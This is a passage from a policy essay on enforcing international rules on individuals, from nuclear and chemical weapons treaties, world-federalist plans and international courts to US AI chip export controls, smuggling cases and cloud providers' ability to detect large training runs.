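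The NRC has also missed safety problems when a company hid them. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The owner had given the NRC misleading information about its inspections, and the NRC had let it postpone a shutdown. The company paid a $5.45 million fine and another $28 million to settle a criminal case, and juries convicted two of its former engineering staff of hiding information. The penalties were much quicker and surer than any the Security Council has managed, but the NRC's detection was weak.

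The NRC and Euratom don't have to stop their own governments from building nuclear weapons. The NRC does not license the American weapons programme, and Euratom's treaty exempts material that a member state is processing for defence. France, a Euratom member, tested its first bomb in 1960. If the Commission had tried to put the French weapons programme under administration, it would have faced the same problem as the IAEA.

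If the governments of countries A and B both want to enforce the limit on the training run, the company is in much the same position as a reactor owner, and the governments can threaten its licence or its access to chips. If A's government secretly wants the model, the company becomes part of a state programme, and A's regulator will be of little use. Researchers who propose an AI agency modelled on the IAEA have to plan for both kinds of government.

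Even in a cooperative country, a rule that binds only the state can miss the people who break it. In 2004 South Korea admitted that government scientists had enriched a tiny quantity of uranium four years earlier, some of it almost to weapons grade, and said they had acted without the government's knowledge. The scientists themselves had no duty to the IAEA. Its Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* criticises the Board for treating South Korea, Egypt, Libya and Iran inconsistently.

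### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, exploited gaps between states' nuclear controls. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and led the enrichment programme that helped the country build a bomb. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

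The work was spread across many countries. Khan's main agent ran a trading company in Dubai. A company in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya, and later said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Engineers and businessmen from Switzerland, Germany and South Africa supplied other equipment. IAEA inspectors could check declared uranium in most of these countries, but the Malaysian factory had no uranium to check because it handled only metal parts.

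Several countries also lacked a law that clearly forbade what the network was doing. Pakistan had never joined the NPT. Treaty members had promised not to supply such equipment to countries without safeguards, but the treaty did not explicitly require them to punish private citizens who did. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010.

Few members of the network were punished severely. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years but never tried him or let foreign investigators question him. Courts in Germany, South Africa and Switzerland convicted several of his suppliers, but most of the sentences were suspended or already served. Pakistan's government says Khan acted on his own. Many outsiders doubt it, partly because Pakistani military aircraft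 appear to have carried some of the cargo. If they are right, he acted only partly as a private citizen, and the pardon may have protected officials as well.

### Turning a treaty into national law

In April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, the Security Council passed Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to "adopt and enforce appropriate laws" that forbid private persons and groups to make, acquire or trade nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (quoted in WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’*, 2022). States must also control exports and guard dangerous materials. This is relay enforcement, so a smuggler would face a national court.

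This arrangement depends on each state doing its part, and it is hard to know how many do. By November 2022, 185 countries had reported to the Security Council's 1540 Committee (2022) on what they had done, and 38 had filed plans for further action. But a report can be little more than a list of laws a country intends to pass.

OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) has better figures on the national laws that Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires.

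| Members with | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Some implementing law | 142 | 166 |
| Laws covering all the basic measures | 107 | 130 |
| No law reported | 47 | 27 |

Twenty-eight years after the convention took effect, a third of its 193 members still lacked a complete set of basic laws. Most of the 27 with no law say they have a draft. Progress has been steady but slow, even though these states joined voluntarily and the OPCW helps them write the laws. The figures may be too favourable, since states report on themselves and some don't know exactly which of their laws apply.

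A smuggler can exploit a gap in a single country's laws. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention partly deals with this by requiring states to punish their own citizens for violations anywhere in the world, and 132 members report a law that fully does so. A chemist from one of those countries could be tried at home for a violation committed in a country with no law against it. An equivalent rule for AI would let a country prosecute one of its engineers for joining a forbidden training run abroad, provided it could get hold of the engineer and the evidence.

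National laws are also slow to catch up when the treaty changes. In June 2020, new entries took effect in the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals, including the Novichok nerve agents that Russian operatives had used in Salisbury, England. Five years later, only 82 members had confirmed that their laws covered the additions, automatically or otherwise. A limit on training compute might need revising much more often than a list of chemicals, so national laws under an AI treaty would do better to refer to a shared list or number that can be updated without a new vote in every parliament.

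National courts decide how far a law implementing a treaty reaches. In Pennsylvania, Carol Bond spread irritant chemicals on the door and car of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it did not believe Congress had meant the law to cover a purely local assault.

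Relay enforcement fails when the government orders the crime. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and told the OPCW that it had given up its stockpile. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. Assad's courts were never going to try the pilots or the officers who sent them. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

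## Can an international body enforce rules on individuals?

An international body with its own laws and courts could have charged the Syrian officers behind the sarin attack even if Assad's government objected, although someone would still have had to arrest them. Admirers of Hamilton's argument have wanted such a body since the 1940s, and governments have created several partial versions.

### From thirteen states to the world

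Reves argued in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945) that wars break out wherever sovereign groups deal with one another without a shared law. If so, no league of sovereign states, including the new United Nations, could keep the peace. The Spectator's *The Scapegoat* (1947) notes that the book became a great success only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

Goodrich, a political scientist who had worked at the UN's founding conference, compared the UN to the Articles of Confederation in *The Amount of World Organization Necessary and Possible*. He wrote that a real world government would need to tax individuals, recruit its own police and try lawbreakers in its own courts. He thought American experience showed that such a government would succeed to the extent that it bypassed its member states. He also expected large countries to want more votes than small ones, since Americans were unlikely to accept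 the same representation as Luxembourg.

The idea was briefly popular. According to *The Politics of World Federation*, the world federalist movement had 151,000 members in 22 countries by 1950. In 1949, 111 members of the US House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy, co-sponsored a resolution to make a world federation an aim of American foreign policy.

In 1958, Grenville Clark, a Wall Street lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, published the most careful plan. As Baratta describes it in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, all countries would disarm over ten years, leaving a World Peace Force as the only army. An elected General Assembly would take over responsibility for peace from the Security Council, with no vetoes. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and India would have 30 votes each, and the smallest states would have one each. New world courts could try anyone who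 broke the disarmament laws, including a head of government.

Clark and Sohn built their plan on Hamilton's argument, but it included ways to coerce states as well as trials. If a state defied a settlement that four-fifths of the assembly had approved, the UN could impose economic sanctions and finally send in the Peace Force.

Some federalists still want international law to bind individuals. *Reforming the United Nations* (2022) argues that sanctions punish whole nations when only their leaders are guilty, and proposes UN laws enforced on individuals instead.

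### The Baruch Plan

The US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, was largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. He and his colleagues doubted that inspectors could keep watch over dangerous plants that governments ran. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium, run the plants and spread them among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and would have plants of their own. The report proposed no punishments.

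Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, added them. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), gives the authority a monopoly on dangerous work and lets it license safer activities, such as research reactors. This would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant that the authority didn't run would be illegal, whatever its owner intended. Baruch wanted penalties for five acts:

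- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material for a bomb illegally
- seizing a plant that the authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence

Baruch left the penalties to later negotiation and never settled who would bear them. He said the UN could punish individuals on the principles the Allies were applying at Nuremberg, so a court might have jailed an engineer for running an unlicensed plant. But probably only a government could seize and hold a plant. Baruch therefore also demanded that no great power be able to veto a punishment. Acheson disliked this part of the plan, and later wrote that Moscow could only see it as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance that threatened the Soviet Union with war. Hamilton had made much the same objection to using force against Virginia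 or New York.

Baruch estimated that a government could build an atomic bomb within a year of seizing a plant, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. An AI authority would have less time to respond, because a government that seized an internationally run data centre could finish the hypothetical training run in 100 days.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out the controls separately. Under Baruch's plan the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union opened its mines and factories to an authority in which it expected to be outvoted. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. His draft treaty relied on relay enforcement, requiring each state to pass a law that punished violators severely.

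Better terms might not have changed the outcome. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted whether an agreement was possible or even desirable. Soviet scientists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946. Within a week the UN's atomic commission had approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

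### Governments have to bargain too

In 1962 the American political scientist Inis Claude argued that national governments arrest isolated offenders, but keep the peace mainly by bargaining with regions, classes and other groups that are too powerful to arrest. He was criticizing federalists who compared a world government to a national one and imagined that national governments keep the peace by arresting people who break the law. Claude argued that people can resist a law together even if it is addressed to them as individuals. A world government would have the same trouble on a larger scale, because its most powerful groups would be nations. Time's *Freedom from Attack* similarly points out that planners of world governments tend to forget the American Civil War.

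In July 1972, a British court jailed five dockworkers' representatives who had defied its order to stop picketing a London depot. Tens of thousands of workers walked out in protest, and Britain's union federation called a one-day general strike. Within a week, the country's highest court ruled in a related case that the union was responsible for its representatives' actions, and the five men were released. Enforcing the law on individuals had provoked more resistance than the government could comfortably handle, so it was relieved to be able to hold the union responsible instead.

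A federalist can accept all of this and still prefer laws on individuals. Every breach of a law that binds only states is a dispute with a state, whereas most people who break a law on individuals will have no powerful group that wants to defend them, so the government has to bargain only over the rest. British courts, for example, continued to jail burglars throughout July 1972. Clark and Sohn also proposed disarming nations, so a leader who refused a summons would have had police but no army.

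This answer is convincing for an existing union but much weaker as a way to create one. States would have to disarm before the courts could safely try their leaders, and a state that can protect its leaders from arrest can also refuse to disarm. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for complete disarmament in 1961 but never carried them out.

### Nuremberg and Yugoslavia

The Nuremberg tribunal tried 22 leading Nazis and convicted 19 of them in 1946. Its judges held that men, not "abstract entities", commit crimes against international law, and that only punishing those men can enforce that law. The judges also declared the SS, the Gestapo and the Nazi party leadership criminal organisations, so that later courts could convict people who had joined willingly and knew about the crimes.

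The trial was possible because Germany had surrendered unconditionally. Allied soldiers guarded the defendants and held the archives. Hamilton hoped that laws enforced on individuals would prevent this kind of war, but the Allies had to win the war before they could enforce such laws.

Trying individuals for what an organisation did is also difficult, because leaders seldom leave written orders and prosecutors can try only a fraction of the people involved. *Liberal Legal Norms Meet Collective Criminality* (Ciorciari, 2011) reviews a book on this problem by the law professor Mark Osiel. The UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia dealt with it through a doctrine called *joint criminal enterprise*, under which someone who joins a group with a criminal purpose can be guilty of other members' foreseeable crimes. The tribunal convicted Duško Tadić of five murders during a raid on a Bosnian village,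 although prosecutors had not proved that he killed anyone.

Osiel thinks the doctrine makes convictions too easy. If a court applied it to the hypothetical training run, each of the forty engineers could be guilty of any foreseeable harm the model later caused, however small their part in the run. Osiel would rely more on the liability of superiors who control an organisation, and would add collective civil penalties on military officers in some circumstances.

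The Yugoslav tribunal had no police, but it eventually accounted for all 161 people it had charged. NATO troops in Bosnia made some of the arrests. Serbia handed over its former president, Slobodan Milošević, in June 2001, one day before a conference of aid donors, and the EU later made Serbia's progress towards membership depend on its help in finding the remaining fugitives. As with Libya and the Lockerbie suspects, other governments put pressure on a whole state to hand over individuals for trial.

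### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) opened in 2002 and tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Around 120 countries belong to it, but not China, Russia or the United States. The ICC relies on governments to make arrests.

By the end of 2025, judges at the International Criminal Court had issued about 60 public arrest warrants, and roughly 30 of the people named in them were still free. Nine people had standing convictions for war crimes or crimes against humanity, all of them from rebel groups or militias. Eight of them came from countries whose governments had asked the Court to investigate.

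Serving leaders have been much harder to arrest. Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, visited several member states after the Court issued a warrant for him in 2009, and none arrested him. Mongolia, another member, welcomed Vladimir Putin in September 2024, eighteen months after the Court had charged him with unlawfully deporting Ukrainian children. The judges can report a member that fails to make an arrest, but the other members have never imposed a serious penalty. The warrants still restrict travel, and Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa in 2023.

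A warrant can also be enforced after a leader loses power. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested the former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague, after his family had fallen out with his successor. The killings in his case dated from 2011 to 2019. That delay may be tolerable for punishing someone, but enforcement that slow would be useless for stopping a training run.

The United States has meanwhile targeted individual officials of the Court, mainly over its investigations of Israelis and Americans. In 2025 it sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors. American companies had to stop serving them, and some European banks did too. The sanctions took effect within days because the judges depended on services that the United States controls, whereas the Court controls very little that a powerful government's leaders need. But the Court did not withdraw its warrant for Israel's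 prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

The threat of prosecution may deter some people the Court never tries. Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons tested this in 2016, using counts of civilians that governments and rebel groups deliberately killed between 1989 and 2011 in countries with a history of civil war. They compared countries that had joined the Court with those that had not, and periods when it was more and less active, adjusting for other influences on violence. Governments killed fewer civilians if their country had joined, and fewer as the Court's investigations increased. Rebels responded less, except for groups that wanted to be recognized as legitimate.

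The study is encouraging, but governments that choose to join may already be less inclined to kill civilians, and statistical adjustments can't fully rule that out. The result for rebels suggests that an AI company that wants foreign customers and investors would be easier to deter than a secret military laboratory.

### European law in national courts

Europe found a way to enforce international rules without an international police force. In 1960 Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, imported a chemical from West Germany and was charged 8 per cent duty. The rate had been 3 per cent when the treaty founding the European Economic Community took effect, and the treaty forbade members to raise duties on one another's goods. The company complained to a Dutch tribunal, which asked the European Court of Justice whether a private company could rely on the treaty. In 1963 the Court ruled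 that it could, establishing the principle of direct effect. Euratom's rules for nuclear companies also depend on this principle.

In the case, the rule bound the Dutch state, a private company accused the state of breaking it, and Dutch judges enforced it. A government usually obeys its own courts because ignoring them would undermine the authority it uses to collect taxes and jail criminals. Judges who rule against a state therefore don't usually need the army that Hamilton assumed they would.

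Direct effect can bind private parties too. In 1976 the European Court of Justice held that the Belgian airline Sabena had to follow the treaty's rule on equal pay for men and women. The European Commission itself fines companies for some offences, such as price-fixing, but it does not imprison anyone. If a company won't pay, national authorities must collect the money.

The EU relies on independent national judges to enforce its rules on individuals. Poland's government set up a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges, and refused to suspend it when the European Court of Justice ordered it to. From October 2021 the Court fined Poland €1 million a day, which the Commission deducted from money it owed the country. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022, though disputes over its replacement continued. The EU could coerce Poland without an army because it had money to withhold, just as the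 US Congress got states to raise the drinking age by threatening to withhold funds.

A similar rule for AI would let a rival company or a citizens' group sue in A's courts to stop the hypothetical training run, even if A's regulator did nothing. The rule would achieve little if A's judges took orders from the government, or if nobody outside the company knew about the run.

### A crime of making forbidden weapons

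*A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Meselson and Robinson, 2004) presents probably the closest model for making it a crime to build forbidden AI. Meselson and Robinson's research group, the Harvard Sussex Program, began drafting the convention in 1996 with help from international lawyers. They start from the fact that individuals make every decision to develop or use biological or chemical weapons, while the existing conventions mainly address states. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers a state's own citizens abroad, does not require the state to try a foreigner who made weapons elsewhere and then entered the country.

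The draft would close this gap. It would be a crime for anyone to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or use biological or chemical weapons, to order or assist such work, or to threaten to use such weapons. Any member state that found a suspect on its territory would have to investigate and, if the evidence justified it, prosecute or extradite the suspect. Acting in an official capacity or under orders would be no defence. The *Draft Code of Crimes against the Peace and Security of Mankind* (1996), a UN text on other international crimes, has a similar rule but lets a court reduce the sentence of someone who followed orders.

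Treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking and torture already require states to prosecute or extradite suspects, and this can work, although slowly. Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, fled to Senegal in 1990. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that Senegal had to prosecute or extradite him, and a special court there convicted him in 2016.

Under a similar treaty on AI, country B or any other member would have to arrest the chief executive on arrival, even if A's government had ordered the run. Like someone on a sanctions list, the chief executive would be safe at home, but would risk prison abroad as well as losing a bank account. A court abroad might struggle to get evidence from A, and a head of government would also be protected while in office. In July 2025 France's highest court annulled a warrant for Assad over sarin attacks because he had been head of state when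 French judges issued it. They could issue another only because he had since lost power.

The chemical and biological definitions would not transfer easily to AI. Meselson and Robinson's draft covers germs, toxins and chemicals unless their purpose is peaceful or otherwise permitted. Nearly every large training run has a plausible commercial purpose, so a court would have trouble using purpose to separate legal runs from illegal ones. Prosecutors could more easily prove that someone had knowingly exceeded a limit on computing operations. The draft also protects anyone who reasonably believed the work was not prohibited. That would probably cover an engineer whose employer had understated the size of the run, but not the chief executive who approved it.

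The Netherlands presented the draft to an EU working group in January 2002, and later that year Britain said it was ready to see it taken forward. Governments have never adopted it.

### A Baruch Plan for AI

Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, has led the most explicit attempt to apply this tradition to AI. The 2024 proposal *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, by Guerreschi and Savio, is modelled on the meeting of five American states that led to the Philadelphia convention. As few as seven countries would start the process and recruit dozens more. An assembly would then write a charter, which would take effect once 65 per cent of participating states had ratified it. The United States and China could join at any time, perhaps with extra votes. The assembly would also create a public-private consortium to build the most capable safe AI, much as Baruch wanted his authority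 to lead the world in atomic research.

In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) calls for a federal organisation of governments to manage AI's gravest risks. He argues that the United States and China cannot be left to write the treaty alone, because other states would refuse to obey strict bans they had not helped to draft. By early 2026 his strategy depended much more on those two countries. He was trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to lead a treaty jointly with China's president, Xi Jinping. The coalition then had ten member organisations and had raised $60,000.

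In these three texts Guerreschi borrows more from the procedure of 1787 than from Hamilton's reason for wanting a new constitution. He does not specify whether the organisation would punish an executive, a company or a government for breaking its bans, whereas Baruch had at least listed the offences. If the organisation could act only against governments, it would have the weakness Hamilton saw in the Confederation. If it could try individuals, the United States and China would have to accept a power over their citizens that both have refused to give the ICC.

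## Can rules be enforced through those who sell and hold AI chips?

The United States already enforces rules on AI development abroad without an international court. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and factories elsewhere make them with American technology, so the US government claims the right to decide who may receive them. Anyone who exports a controlled chip without the necessary licence breaks American law, even if the chip has never been in America. These rules mainly bind those who sell, ship or hold the chips, although their purpose is to limit what companies and armies in China can build.

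### Countries, companies and people

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls and aims them at several kinds of target.

| Target | Main rule in December 2026 | Who must obey it |
|---|---|---|
| China and other countries under a US arms embargo | A licence for advanced AI chips | Exporters |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | The same, unless the buyer is American | Exporters |
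| Data centres anywhere | A licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Chip sellers and data centre owners |
| Listed companies | A licence for American goods and technology | Exporters |
| US citizens and residents | A licence to support advanced chip production in China | The individuals themselves |

In October 2022, BIS began to require licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China and made clear that it would usually refuse them. A rule on a whole country is easy to apply, because an exporter needs to know only where the chips are going. But it treats a Shanghai hospital that wants chips to read scans the same way as an army laboratory.

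The government has also changed how strict its rules are several times. It restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS has considered applications for somewhat better chips case by case since January 2026. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this change could let up to one million chips into China.

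BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence for American goods. It added Huawei in 2019 and another 140 entities in December 2024, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. Listing a company doesn't restrict other buyers, such as a hospital, but the listed company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones. That November it suspended the extension for a year, under a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on its rare earth exports.

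### American engineers in Chinese chip plants

The October 2022 rule also restricted what "US persons" could do to help develop or produce certain chips in China, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. They needed a licence to support Chinese plants that made processors at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, or similarly advanced memory chips.

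American suppliers reacted within days. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reports that the equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had begun or were preparing to withdraw staff from China's most advanced memory-chip maker. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, thought hundreds of Chinese-American executives might have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship. An analysis on the website of WITA, a Washington trade association, rejected claims that every American in the industry had to resign, but noted that people were acting on how they expected the government to enforce the rule.

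Staff at AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes chip equipment, responded in different ways. Two American citizens stopped being "core technical personnel" but remained employees, according to Shen's *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*. Its chief executive, Gerald Yin, kept his job. AMEC listed him as an American citizen in its annual report for 2022 and as Chinese in its report for 2024, according to Caixin Global's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026).

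The rule changed people's behaviour faster than most of the sanctions on Russian businesspeople, probably because it only required them to change their own work. But someone who values that work more than American citizenship can escape the rule by giving up the citizenship, and will still have the expertise. It is hard to say how much the loss of American staff slowed Chinese chipmaking, because the same rule cut off equipment. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor, so the controls as a whole had not kept the industry at the level BIS had chosen.

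### Fines, and the threat to cut off supplies

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to sending American goods to Iran and agreed to a penalty of up to $1.19 billion. It promised to discipline 35 employees, but paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. When BIS found out, in April 2018, it banned American companies from supplying ZTE, which soon had to stop its main operations. President Trump said too many Chinese jobs were at stake. BIS lifted the ban that July, after ZTE had paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted outside monitors.

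The ban therefore achieved more than the first fine had. ZTE could pay a billion dollars but couldn't make its products without American parts, just as a reactor owner can pay a fine but can't operate without a licence. But the government found the ban too destructive to keep. American prosecutors have had the same problem with large banks.

More recent penalties have been smaller. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling disk drives to Huawei. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling it to a Chinese military university and paid about $140 million. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping equipment to China's largest chipmaker through South Korea.

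A civil fine for an export violation generally cannot exceed twice the value of the goods. Suppose a company earns 60 cents of profit on each dollar of chips it sells. The largest fine per dollar of chips is two dollars, so it deters the sale only if the chance of punishment is above 30 per cent. For a company that depends on American technology, the threat of being cut off from supplies adds a good deal to the deterrent.

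### The Super Micro servers

The largest American prosecution so far concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into computers. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the indictment, unsealed in March 2026, of Wally Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice-president of the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

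Prosecutors allege that the three men used a company in Southeast Asia as a false customer, directing it to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to Taiwan and then delivered them to the customer. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Between late April and mid-May 2025, about $510 million worth went to China this way. False paperwork led Super Micro's own staff to believe that the Southeast Asian company was using the servers itself.

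Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers during an inspection in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China. In December, on the eve of a Commerce Department visit, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to replicas. During the visit, Sun pretended to be an assistant at the customer's law firm, according to the indictment.

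AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break the export controls and to obstruct justice. He must testify if prosecutors ask him, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May. The main charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Chang lives in Taiwan and has not been arrested.

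Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says that the company is not a defendant. The company has since cut ties with all three men. American law could make it liable for its employees' crimes, but evidence that the men had deceived its compliance team may have influenced prosecutors' decision not to charge it. If the allegations are true, the compliance team was checking sales that a board member had arranged, which shows how weak a company's monitoring can be against its own leaders.

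### How many chips reach China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and most estimates start from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power.

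To estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China, Epoch AI first added up those that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing. The total was nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, half of them in the Super Micro case. Epoch AI reduced this total because some reports may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. It then increased the total to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter is detected. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

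The second method started with sellers in China. Reporters had found dozens of dealers in banned chips, so Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each and added an estimate for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median was 700,000. The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that some overlap was almost certain.

Much of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggled chips is detected, which Epoch AI estimated partly from figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the known cases were genuine, a detection rate of 80 per cent would mean about 375,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10 per cent would mean 3 million.

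*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier study by the Washington think tank CNAS, used a similar method to estimate that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling through Malaysia could explain the difference.

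On the central estimate, a company that had all the smuggled chips could carry out eleven training runs like the invented one at the same time, but the chips are spread among many buyers. Smuggled chips can also cost up to twice the normal price, so the controls probably make large runs in China harder. But CNAS cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which would be unlikely during a severe shortage.

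### Sellers within reach and buyers beyond it

By December 2026 the Justice Department had brought at least five cases over Nvidia equipment, against 14 defendants. In one, a supposed property company in Florida that had never completed a property deal ordered chips for buyers in China. In another, workers at a Houston warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that didn't exist. Most of the schemes needed someone in America, and that person is usually the one caught.

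The buyers are in a different position, because selling American-controlled chips is legal inside China. Hamilton's argument requires a court that can reach the individuals concerned, and no American court can reach a buyer in Shenzhen. Relay enforcement would require China to punish the buyer, but China has never agreed to the controls and has strong reasons to want the chips. American prosecutors can therefore only make smuggling riskier for middlemen, and others will replace them as long as the profits are good. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported deals, while BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement.

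CNAS suggested paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as the American financial regulator does. This could work well against smuggling because smugglers rely on packers, drivers and accountants who earn little from it. A warehouse worker in Malaysia, for example, might be able to quickly report smuggling that American inspectors missed.

### What Nvidia knew about its customers

Chip companies can also act as gatekeepers, because they choose their customers. Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China, but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he now believed they were. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public admission.

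Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the data centres it inspected. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating the company. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections gave the impression that it "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", as Huang put it (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

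Huang maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it *believed* was diverting them to China. Export law usually depends on what the seller knew or had reason to know, which gives a seller some reason not to look closely at its customers. House investigators had questioned Huang in private two days before the hearing. The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The count suggests how hard it would be to prove what he knew, though it doesn't prove that he was avoiding anything, since the chief executive of a huge company can't know every customer.

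Nvidia is harder to deter than the cloud company in the invented case, because it has more to lose by turning a customer away. Megaspeed had bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia's hardware. Requiring sellers to make specific checks, such as matching every serial number to a working machine, would be easier to enforce than forbidding them to sell to customers they suspect.

### What a cloud company can see

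A seller loses most of its control over chips once it ships them, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. As part of normal business, the cloud company also learns who pays the bill, how many chips the customer is using, how much electricity the chips consume and how much data passes between them. Steady, heavy traffic among thousands of chips suggests a training run.

These figures allow a rough check on a compute limit. In the invented case, 58,500 chips running at peak speed would perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so the cloud company can be certain that the run is below the limit of 10²⁶ operations for the first 20 days. After that, it needs to know how fast the chips are actually running. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the run would pass the limit on day 50, which gives the company a month from day 20 to ask questions.

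A cloud company normally can't read the customer's code or data, and encryption can hide them even from its engineers. It also can't tell whether the finished model will be dangerous or see what the customer is doing elsewhere. If a developer rented 19,500 chips from each of three cloud companies, each company would record about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations by day 100, and none would see a breach.

A government register of large clusters could help if every cloud company reported its biggest customers and officials added up the totals. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. That threshold is about 101,000 chips at the peak speed assumed for the invented run, so the cluster in country B would have been too small to report.

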